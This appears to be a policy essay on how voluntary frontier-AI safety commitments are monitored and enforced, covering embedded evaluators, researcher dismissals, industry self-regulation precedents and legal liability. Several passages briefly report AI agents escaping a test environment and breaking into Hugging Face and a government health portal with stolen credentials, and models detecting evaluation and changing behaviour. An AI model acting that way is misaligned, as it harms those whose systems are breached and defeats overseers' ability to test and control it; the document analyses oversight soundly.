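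A zero in this study means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence that a company kept a commitment, but the company may still have kept it. Suppose that 12 of the 16 companies keep a commitment and only half of those 12 publish evidence of it. Six companies then score a point and ten score zero. Six of those ten kept the commitment, so punishing every company that scored zero would punish more companies that kept it than companies that broke it.

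The problem is worst for the security of model weights, where companies have good reason for secrecy because a detailed account of their defences could help a thief. The companies had also never promised to publish such evidence, except in the commitment on public reporting. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but they think most companies could disclose more without harming themselves. On weight security, they note that at least one company had satisfied each indicator.

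The method can also score companies too high. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4 per cent, compared with 40.7 per cent for the other companies. The members may have kept their promises better or only documented their compliance better.

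Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report on what they have done about each commitment, for instance six months after signing. If the statement itself required this report, a company that published nothing would be in breach, and anyone could see this as soon as the deadline passed.

### The Seoul commitments and a missed deadline

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments had a deadline of this sort. Sixteen companies made the commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework describing how it would assess its models, which risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model posed them. In extreme cases it would not develop or deploy the model. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025).

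*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 companies had published no framework by November 2025, nine months after the deadline. The eight included all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft in February and said it would revise the draft within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out in May that xAI had missed this deadline too, and xAI published its framework in August.

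Anyone could quickly check whether a company had met the deadline by looking at its website. But outsiders have a much harder time telling whether a company follows its framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria and gave them low scores. They found many commitments too vague for readers to predict what the company would do or determine whether it had kept its word. A company could therefore meet the deadline with a framework so vague that any later breach would be hard to see.

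The best-known complaint also concerned a publication. In August 2025, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. The company had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March and published a document about its safety only weeks later. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. The facts were public and hardly disputed, so the disagreement was about what the commitments required.

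One remedy is to have an outsider check whether a company follows its own framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) lists Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 as having promised to commission such reviews. The reviewer would need access to internal records that most outsiders never see.

### What accidents reveal

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. The agents had then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to get information for a task. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and METR released a detailed report in late August, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

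Other companies then admitted to similar incidents, and more of OpenAI's own became public. One of its agents had broken into an Australian government health portal in June. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the government did not hear about it until September. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

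An accident can prompt investigators to look at practices that had attracted little attention. But accidents are a poor way to monitor a promise, because a careless developer may go years without one, and an accident may happen even when a developer has kept its word. Accidents also tend to reveal a breach only after the harm the promise was meant to prevent.

### Evaluators with a desk in the company

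Before 2026, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe how these evaluators often had limited access, information and time. Apollo Research, an evaluation group, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, which an evaluator cannot examine by testing the model.

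On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that frontier developers give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, access badges and company laptops. Amodei committed Anthropic to this at once, and Altman promised that OpenAI would follow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. The Joint Commitment that both companies signed later that month also promised independent auditors, but did not replace these broader pledges.

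Anthropic first named as an evaluator the consultancy Accenture, which it would pay directly and with which it already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this with an open letter by a group of evaluators arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. METR is more independent. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes.

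In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. METR is the only evaluator with this much access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's permission to publish.

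OpenAI announced its own programme a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each covering particular questions. METR's first assessment concerns a single large training run, while Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that this makes Goodfire's role look more like contract work than auditing.

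Apollo Research has published the fullest terms. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Tools and systems broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Agreed claims, models and periods |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
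| Publishing | No prior approval | Own conclusions, but what staff say needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
| Explaining the limits | METR may describe redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified | Apollo may explain how redactions and refusals limit its conclusions |

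Critics argue that OpenAI has not delivered what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and only two seemed able to talk to employees. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to talk to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time. Mowshowitz thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the agreement OpenAI signed at the White House, but not Altman's own pledge.

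Altman never defined "employee-like access". But Amodei had described it publicly, and by November critics could compare OpenAI's terms with the access Anthropic had given METR under the same name. Because the terms were published, critics noticed the shortfall within days of the announcement. In this way, the first company to fulfil a vague promise can set a standard for the others.

### What a well-placed evaluator can tell the public

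METR's reviews of Anthropic's work under earlier arrangements suggest how much an evaluator with good access might find. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of what Anthropic's February report on its own risks had argued about models automating research, and expected Anthropic to update the public version. A later Anthropic report covered the models the company had on 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that these models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

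METR published this second review on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it concerned. Someone relying only on Anthropic's report might never have learned of the possible crossing. But 16 weeks is longer than the three months of testing in the example pledge. If developers want to correct a breach before release, an evaluator would need to be able to raise an alarm before finishing a full report.

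Redaction is another problem. METR's companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on about 11 weeks of internal data and on interviews with staff. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also said METR's work was separate from the embedded evaluators promised in September.

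In such cases the public has to take the evaluator's word. That may be enough if the evaluator has a good reputation and can say which conclusions rest on hidden evidence, as METR could. But an evaluator's word is weaker support for joint punishment than evidence everyone can read, because a customer who doubts the evaluator cannot check the evidence.

Even with unlimited access, an evaluator could not check every promise. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, and that access to the weights and training records does not solve this. An evaluator can establish from records whether a company tested a model for three months, but will find it much harder to establish that the model will behave as the company promised.

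### Staff who talk to outsiders

Employees often know about a breach long before anyone else, and evaluators depend on them to learn where to look. Suppose that each month evaluators have a 20 per cent chance of discovering a hidden breach, staff have a 20 per cent chance of revealing it, and there is a 10 per cent chance that it is exposed in some other way, all independently. The breach then has a 58 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9) of staying hidden that month, and discovery takes 2.4 months on average. If staff stop talking to outsiders, the average rises to 3.6 months. If their silence also halves the evaluators' chance of discovering the breach, the average rises to 5.3 months.

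At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dismissals tested how safe the company's staff felt to talk. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni had worked with other companies on a commitment to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring.

The researchers described the dismissals in posts and a letter on 8 October. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, only verbally and without details, that he was fired for the way he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job, and he believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Balesni understood OpenAI to be implying that he had leaked its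 intellectual property, which he denied. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Wang thought the lesson for remaining staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next.

OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would continue to forgive mistakes made in good faith. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces the statement, in which OpenAI also promised to go ahead with embedded assessors. OpenAI did not say what information the researchers had mishandled, explaining that it generally keeps employment matters private.

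Outsiders cannot tell from this which account is right. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most commenters believed the researchers, but that partly reflects OpenAI's earlier reputation. A company needs to be able to dismiss someone who gives away its secrets. But if the reasons stay private, other employees cannot tell what is allowed and may become more cautious, even if the dismissals were justified. The approval list in OpenAI's later agreement with Apollo Research makes clearer what is allowed, but it also lets the company choose who may speak freely.

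Signatories to a joint statement could agree on a list of facts that any employee may give a named evaluator without permission, such as when testing began, what it found and who decided to release the model. The list would exclude source code and customer data. If OpenAI and METR had worked under such a list, METR could have said whether Korbak had told it anything not on the list.

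## Deciding who punishes a breach

When employees or evaluators reveal a breach, the developer loses nothing unless somebody acts on it. The table shows who could act against a developer that skipped its promised three months of testing.

| Punisher | What it can withhold | What punishing costs it |
|---|---|---|
| Fellow signatories | Joint research, warnings about attacks, their own restraint | The benefits of working together, and perhaps retaliation |
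| Customers | Orders | Switching, possibly to a worse model |
| Employees | Their work, and their silence | Pay and shares, unless a rival hires them at once |
| Investors | Capital and votes | The profit they expected from the company |
| Campaigners | Approval | Little money, but their credibility if the charge is wrong |
| Governments | Contracts and access to their markets | Officials' time, and perhaps a slower domestic industry |

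Some of these punishers have already put pressure on AI developers. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown followed within days. WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* describes the essay as a response to Coxon. According to TheWrap, Amodei gave two other reasons: AI's growing ability to build its successors, and the Hugging Face incident. Altman said the same weekend that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public because of everything happening with safety. An analyst told TheWrap that investors in Anthropic were being asked to pay for its "safety credibility", which suggests they could pay less if it lost that credibility.

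Business customers can write penalties into their contracts. *United States*, Tam's guide to the new state laws, advises companies to review their agreements with AI developers for safety and reporting duties. The US Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation into several AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The investigation concerns possible deception and risks to consumers, so the companies might have faced it even if they had signed no commitments.

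### Why each would rather leave it to others

Deterring breaches is a public good, meaning that everyone benefits, even those who did nothing to bring it about. Suppose a developer has 20 large customers and will reform if at least 12 of them leave. A customer that leaves loses 1. If the developer reforms, every customer gains 2, including those that stayed. All 20 agree that the developer broke its promise, so wording the promise more clearly would not help.

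A customer's decision matters only if exactly 11 of the other 19 leave. If fewer leave, it pays 1 for nothing. If more leave, it could have had the gain of 2 for free. Let q be the chance that exactly 11 others leave. Leaving is worthwhile only if

2q − 1 > 0,

so q has to be above 50 per cent. If each of the others independently has a 60 per cent chance of leaving, q is only about 18 per cent, and the customer stays. The others reason in the same way, so the developer keeps its customers, although a departure by all 20 would have left each of them better off by 1.

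In Hadfield and Weingast's boycott model, each buyer knew that the boycott would fail if it didn't take part. The 20 customers could create the same situation by agreeing on which 12 would leave, but each would prefer to be one of the other eight. They could also rely on someone who gains from punishing the breach, such as a competitor that wins the lost orders. Or they could share the cost of punishment, for instance by paying an association to do it.

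### Experiments with and without penalties

People sometimes pay to punish, even when a selfish person would leave it to others. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested how such punishment affects agreements that no outside authority enforces. The title refers to Thomas Hobbes's claim that covenants without the sword are only words.

In this series of experiments at Indiana University, eight people repeatedly divided tokens between a safe investment, which paid 5 cents per token, and a shared pool. If the group put X tokens into the pool, each earned 23 − 0.25X cents, so every extra token reduced the return on the others, as an extra boat in a fishery reduces the other boats' catch. The group earned most with 36 tokens in the pool. At that point, a player who added one more gained about 7.6 cents, while the other seven together lost about 7.9. If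 all eight considered only their own earnings, they would put in 64 tokens, and the pool would yield about 40 per cent of the largest possible surplus over the safe investment.

Players received either 10 or 25 tokens per round, and those with 25 could overuse the pool much more. Some groups could talk face to face before each round, but afterwards learned only the group's total, so they couldn't tell who had broken a promise. In other groups, players saw what each person had invested and could pay 5 to 20 cents to fine someone 10 to 80 cents.

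| Condition | Tokens each | Share of the maximum surplus | Defections |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discussion, no fines | 10 | 37 per cent | |
| No discussion, no fines | 25 | −3 per cent | |
| Discussion before every round | 10 | Close to 100 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Discussion before every round | 25 | 62 per cent | 13 per cent |
| Fines without discussion | 25 | 39 per cent, but fees and fines wiped out the gain | |
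| One discussion, then fines | 25 | 85 per cent, or 69 after fees and fines | |
| Groups that adopted their own plan and fines | 25 | 93 per cent | 4 per cent |

Promises alone worked far better here than Hobbes would have expected. When players had 10 tokens each, they broke their word in only 19 of 368 cases. Promises worked less well when players had 25 tokens and could gain more by breaking them. Players still punished breaches to some extent by insulting the unknown culprit, and culprits often went back to keeping their word.

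Fines without an agreement were largely a waste of money. Some players who had been fined took revenge on whoever they suspected of fining them, often the people who had invested least. Groups did best when they chose both the plan and the fines themselves. Only four of the six groups offered this choice took it, and the other two averaged 56 per cent. The four may have been more cooperative to begin with.

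Later experiments have produced conflicting results on whether penalties help. Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, also used a shared resource and found that punishment did not raise its yield, whether or not people could talk. Informal agreements worked significantly better.

Penalties seem to matter more when some members gain more than others, as is the case among AI developers. In *Covenants before the swords*, Koch, Nikiforakis and Noussair (2020) studied such groups, whose members could punish one another and retaliate. When members could talk from the start, nearly 90 per cent of groups reached an agreement, and members almost always kept it because of the threat of punishment. Groups with an agreement punished about 95 per cent less than groups without one. But about 80 per cent of the agreements set contributions below the most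 efficient level, usually to spare the members who gained least. Groups that could not talk until halfway through were less likely to reach an agreement if their members had already been punishing one another.

This suggests that developers should agree on the penalties when they sign, before any dispute arises. They should also expect that the developer with the least to gain will limit what everyone commits to. The experiments don't show how well promises hold when billions of dollars are at stake. They also involved small groups, often in the same room, where an insult from a colleague may hurt more than criticism hurts a company.

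### How diamond dealers and cotton merchants punish

Bernstein has also studied two trades in which an association organises the punishment. Her *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992) describes the New York Diamond Dealers Club, which had about 2,000 members. Dealers often agreed on a sale with a handshake and handed over valuable stones on credit. Disputes between members had to go to the club's arbitrators instead of a court. The arbitrators kept a case private as long as the loser paid. If he didn't, the club posted a notice of his failure to pay in its trading hall, and diamond exchanges in other countries did the same. The club could also suspend or expel him.

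*Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry* (2001) describes a similar system among American cotton merchants and textile mills. Arbitrators applied detailed written trade rules. If a member refused to comply with their decision, its association could expel it and tell the rest of the trade.

Both systems separate the original dispute from the offence that everyone punishes. Other dealers don't need to know whether a stone matched its description, only whether the loser obeyed the arbitrators, which is much easier to judge. Dealers also lose little by avoiding an expelled trader, since they can buy from hundreds of others. The expelled trader loses a great deal, because he needs to make deals every week with people who have heard about his expulsion. As a backup, the courts could enforce an arbitrator's award.

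Most of these conditions don't hold among the handful of AI developers. They compete more than they trade with each other, so expelling one wouldn't cut it off from its customers. Those customers can't easily replace it, because only a few companies make comparable models. Developers also release major models only a few times a year, so they have fewer chances to reward or punish each other than a dealer has in a month.

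AI developers could still borrow the practice of separating the original dispute from the offence of not complying with a ruling on it. Suppose a panel ordered the developer that retrained its model to repeat its tests within 60 days and let an evaluator confirm the result. Customers might never understand the argument about retraining, but they could see whether the evaluator had confirmed the tests by the deadline.

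### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

American chemical companies adopted a code called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, a few years after a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Their trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made it a condition of membership. Members had to accept guiding principles and follow codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution. They assessed their own progress, and the association did not expel companies for falling behind.

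In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary code, with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. They used the emissions that plants have to report to the US government, weighted by toxicity and adjusted for each plant's size and line of business. Companies that polluted more for their size were more likely to join, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because poor performers can benefit from the code's reputation without doing what it requires.

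Such a comparison can mislead, because dirtier companies might have joined expecting trouble and might have improved even more slowly outside the programme. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger addressed this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), which covers 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. They used the characteristics of a company's other plants to predict whether it would join, and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress.

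The same two economists found a very different result for accidents, estimating in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) that membership reduced the likelihood of an accident by 69 per cent. One plausible explanation is that an accident damages the company's own plant and injures its own staff, while neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions. If so, the code helped companies do what already served their interests, but did not make them take on costs to protect others.

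Both pollution studies end before the mid-2000s, when the association began requiring certification by outside auditors, so they can't show whether auditors would have solved the problem. But they show that a prominent code can fail when members assess themselves and lose nothing by doing badly, even when the whole industry's reputation is at stake.

### INPO and the nuclear operators

American nuclear operators built much stronger penalties into their programme. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. Public support for nuclear energy had fallen from 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent in 1979, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, so a failure at one company's plant had hurt the whole industry. The fullest account of the institute is *Hostages of Each Other*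 (1994) by the political scientist Joseph Rees.

INPO sends teams to inspect each plant, usually about every two years. The teams include experienced staff from other operators, who know what to look for and take ideas back to their own plants. INPO then gives the plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the grades from the public, which makes operators more willing to speak openly, but it shows the grades to the industry's chief executives at a private annual meeting. An executive whose plant has a poor grade has to face colleagues who know that an accident there could close their plants too.

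The operators' mutual insurer also requires its members to belong to INPO and charges them more if their grades are poor. This partly solves the public-good problem, because punishing a careless operator with higher premiums is in the insurer's own interest.

The institute can rely on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has the power to shut a plant down. Rees describes how INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a damning assessment, and the company's two top executives soon left. Pressure from other chief executives had not been enough by itself, but it became much more powerful once the regulator had acted.

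American plants became more reliable over the following years, but the commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so the improvement doesn't show how much INPO achieved. AI developers would find it hard to copy INPO in full, because they don't share an insurer that grades their safety and no regulator can close them down as the commission closed Peach Bottom. Live Science argues that AI developers, like nuclear operators, are hostages of one another, but notes that nuclear materials are easier to count than algorithms.

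### The November 2026 statement on Anthropic

AI developers have no institute of this kind, and the most public attempt to punish a developer has come from campaigners. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a short statement titled "MisAnthropic". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reports three grounds for the charge: that Anthropic is racing to be the first to build AI able to improve itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, that it has undercut its own safety pledges, and that it has lobbied for regulation that serves its interests. The organisers pointed in particular to February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards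 were inadequate. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that they also alleged it had tried to weaken bills in California and New York.

At least 80 people had signed the statement when it appeared. They included the computer scientist and Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the physicists Max Tegmark and Sheldon Glashow, and Oliver Hart, the economist who worked with Frydlinger on guiding principles in contracts. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) also lists the psychologist Steven Pinker and Guillaume Verdon, known for wanting AI to advance faster. Tegmark urged investors to think twice before risking "the lives of their loved ones".

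Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion at a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion. By the end of the first day of trading, the company was worth $1.75 trillion, according to WPXI. This rise of about 17 per cent doesn't show what effect the statement had, because nobody knows how the shares would have traded without it.

Investors who believed the statement could still have had reason to buy shares. If racing to build self-improving AI makes Anthropic more profitable, its shareholders gain while the danger falls on everyone. Anthropic had told investors that each version of Claude can help build the next, and presented this as a possible competitive advantage. Investors are therefore likely to punish a breach only when they expect it to cost the company money, for instance through lawsuits or lost customers.

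The statement also gave potential punishers little to coordinate on. "Safe AI company" is a broad standard, and some signatories want AI to slow down while others want it to speed up. The signatories asked readers to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power", but customers couldn't tell from this what Anthropic would have to do to win back their business. A demand such as "restore the commitment to pause by 1 March" would have given customers and employees a date on which to act together.

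### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a body that could do some of this work permanently. The idea goes back to July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation to test the most powerful models before release. He expected industry to provide most of the money. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

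Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokers. FINRA can fine or expel a broker. Expulsion is severe because the law requires nearly all firms that deal in securities with the public to belong. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA and approves its rules.

The three developers first wanted federal oversight too. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* still suggested that the industry and the administration might soon agree on a federally overseen body. The plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. In late September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight. They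 had tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the Authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (金融界, 2026) reports that it would also turn the developers' earlier voluntary pledges into specific standards of practice. The planners had not set out any powers of enforcement or decided whether the Authority would test models itself, as a centre in the US Commerce Department does now. In these reports, the Authority was still a plan, and its founders were looking for a chief executive.

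| | Responsible Care before certification | INPO | FINRA | The planned Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The companies themselves | Teams that include staff of other operators | FINRA's own examiners | Certified auditors, and perhaps the Authority |
| What a poor performer loses | Almost nothing | Standing among chief executives, and higher premiums | Fines, or the right to do business | Undecided |
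| Government behind it | Ordinary environmental law | A regulator that can close plants | A regulator that approves its rules | None planned |

Turning vague pledges into standards would help with classification, and certified auditors would help with detection. Together, these would be an improvement on Responsible Care in its early years. But unless someone outside the Authority cares about membership, a developer it expelled could keep selling its models as before.

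Governments could make losing a certificate expensive. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (LaForge and Orr, 2026) proposes that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and members of the European Union make access to their combined markets conditional on testing and independent audits. If they accepted the Authority's certificates as proof of both, a firm that lost its certificate could lose access to those markets. Large customers and insurers could have a similar effect by asking for a certificate before signing a contract.

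The more a certificate is worth, however, the more power its issuers have over their competitors. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, has already accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails, but objects to the largest developers deciding what they are. The founders could answer part of this objection by giving smaller developers and outsiders a majority on the Authority's board. They would also need legal advice before using expulsion as a penalty, since competition law may treat a joint decision to exclude a rival as an offence, whatever the reason.

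## Legal effects of a statement that is not a contract

Firms usually leave a joint statement unenforceable on purpose, so that a signatory that breaks it risks its reputation but doesn't owe the others damages. This protects them only from claims under contract law. A regulator can still sue a company for misleading the public about its promises, and so can investors it misled. A court can also find that it was illegal for the firms to make the promises together.

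### How firms keep a promise out of contract law

In 1913, the New York firm Rose and Frank signed an arrangement with two English paper manufacturers, J. R. Crompton & Brothers and Brittains. It gave Rose and Frank the exclusive right to sell the manufacturers' tissue for carbon paper in the United States and Canada. The firms wrote that this was not "a formal or legal agreement" and that courts in the United States and England would not have jurisdiction over it. Instead, they would "honourably pledge themselves" to carry it out. In 1919, the English companies ended the arrangement without the agreed notice, and Crompton refused to deliver goods for which it had already accepted orders. Rose and Frank sued over both the termination and the undelivered orders.

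The trial judge thought the honour clause contradicted the rest of the document and treated the arrangement as a contract. The Court of Appeal reversed this in 1923, because businesses are free to rely on each other's good faith instead of the law. Two of its three judges also thought the orders were unenforceable. In a decision reported in 1925, the House of Lords agreed that the arrangement was not a contract but held that each accepted order was. Crompton could therefore end the arrangement without notice, but it had to pay for failing to deliver goods under the orders it had accepted. Similarly, if AI developers signed a confidentiality contract to carry out a non-binding pledge, a court could enforce that contract.

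The firms needed the honour clause because English courts presume that businesses intend their agreements to be binding. American courts don't require such an intention, but a clear statement that a promise has no legal effect can prevent a contract from forming. If firms don't specify whether their joint statement is binding, a judge has to decide.

A promise can also be too vague to be a contract. In 1941, the House of Lords refused to enforce an agreement to buy a van "on hire-purchase terms" because there were many kinds of hire-purchase terms and nobody could tell which the parties meant. A promise of "responsible" development would probably also be too vague, but a promise of three months' testing might be specific enough.

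English and American courts also generally require consideration, meaning each side gives something in exchange for the other's promise. A developer that announces a testing policy to the world receives nothing in exchange. But when several developers promise each other to test, each promise can be consideration for the others. Developers making a precise joint pledge therefore rely heavily on an explicit disclaimer to prevent it from being a contract.

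A company can also describe its policy without promising to keep it. In the 1980s, the bank Kleinwort Benson lent money to a subsidiary of Malaysia Mining. Malaysia Mining refused to guarantee the loan, but wrote that its policy was to ensure that the subsidiary could meet its liabilities. After the subsidiary collapsed, the Court of Appeal held in 1989 that Malaysia Mining had truthfully described its policy at the time and had not promised to keep it. If a developer writes that its policy is to test every model for three months, it may not have promised to test next year's models for that long.

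### Deception claims over public promises

American law forbids deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that misleads the public even if no contract exists. Under the commission's long-standing policy, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choices. The commission doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone.

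A voluntary industry code can lead to such a case. In 2012, the FTC alleged that Google had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about whether it would track them. It also alleged that Google had misrepresented its compliance with the code of the Network Advertising Initiative, an industry association. Google agreed to pay $22.5 million without admitting liability.

The commission could seek this penalty because Google was already subject to an order from an earlier privacy case. The commission usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. Instead, it obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 and in 2019 agreed to pay $5 billion over alleged violations.

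Breaking a promise is not always deceptive. A developer may sincerely intend to test every model for three months, later change its mind, and announce this before releasing the next model. Customers who buy that model know what they are getting. If the developer skips the tests but leaves the promise on its website, the FTC has a much stronger case. The FTC would still have to show that the promise mattered to consumers, which is easier for a promise about testing than for one about a board committee. A commentary from the Cato Institute suggests that the FTC could punish broken promises in the Joint Commitment, but raises the question of who would decide whether a company's controls were "robust".

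Campaigners have also used consumer law. The activist Marc Kasky sued Nike over public statements defending conditions in its suppliers' factories, and in 2002 California's Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed under laws against false advertising. Nike settled for $1.5 million. Californian voters later limited such suits to people who had lost money or property.

Companies now seem to take this risk more seriously. *A Note on Corporate Climate Alliances and Legal Risk* (Dewey and Husselbee, 2023) reports that at least 14 companies in the S&P 500 had listed "greenwashing", or misleading environmental claims, as a risk in their annual reports by March 2023, up from none in 2020.

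### What investors can sue over

American investors can sue a company if a false statement about something important caused them a loss, but these suits have often failed when the statement came from a code of ethics. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after an investigation into his relationship with a contractor and his expense reports. Shareholders sued, arguing that the company's code of conduct had misled them. A federal appeals court rejected their argument in 2017 because a code of conduct is "inherently aspirational". It describes how the company hopes its staff will behave, so one executive's misconduct doesn't make it false.

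Investors did better against the coal company Massey Energy, which had publicised its safety record, including figures for working time lost to injuries. In April 2010, an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 people. The investors alleged that the figures were false and that Massey had known of serious safety problems. A judge let the case proceed in 2012, and the parties later settled for $265 million.

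The two cases differ because an outsider could check Massey's figures. A developer that tells investors it is committed to safety is in a position like Hewlett-Packard's. If it falsely tells them that independent evaluators tested every model for three months, its position is closer to Massey's. Since Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, many more investors could bring such a claim.

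### The legal price of a precise promise

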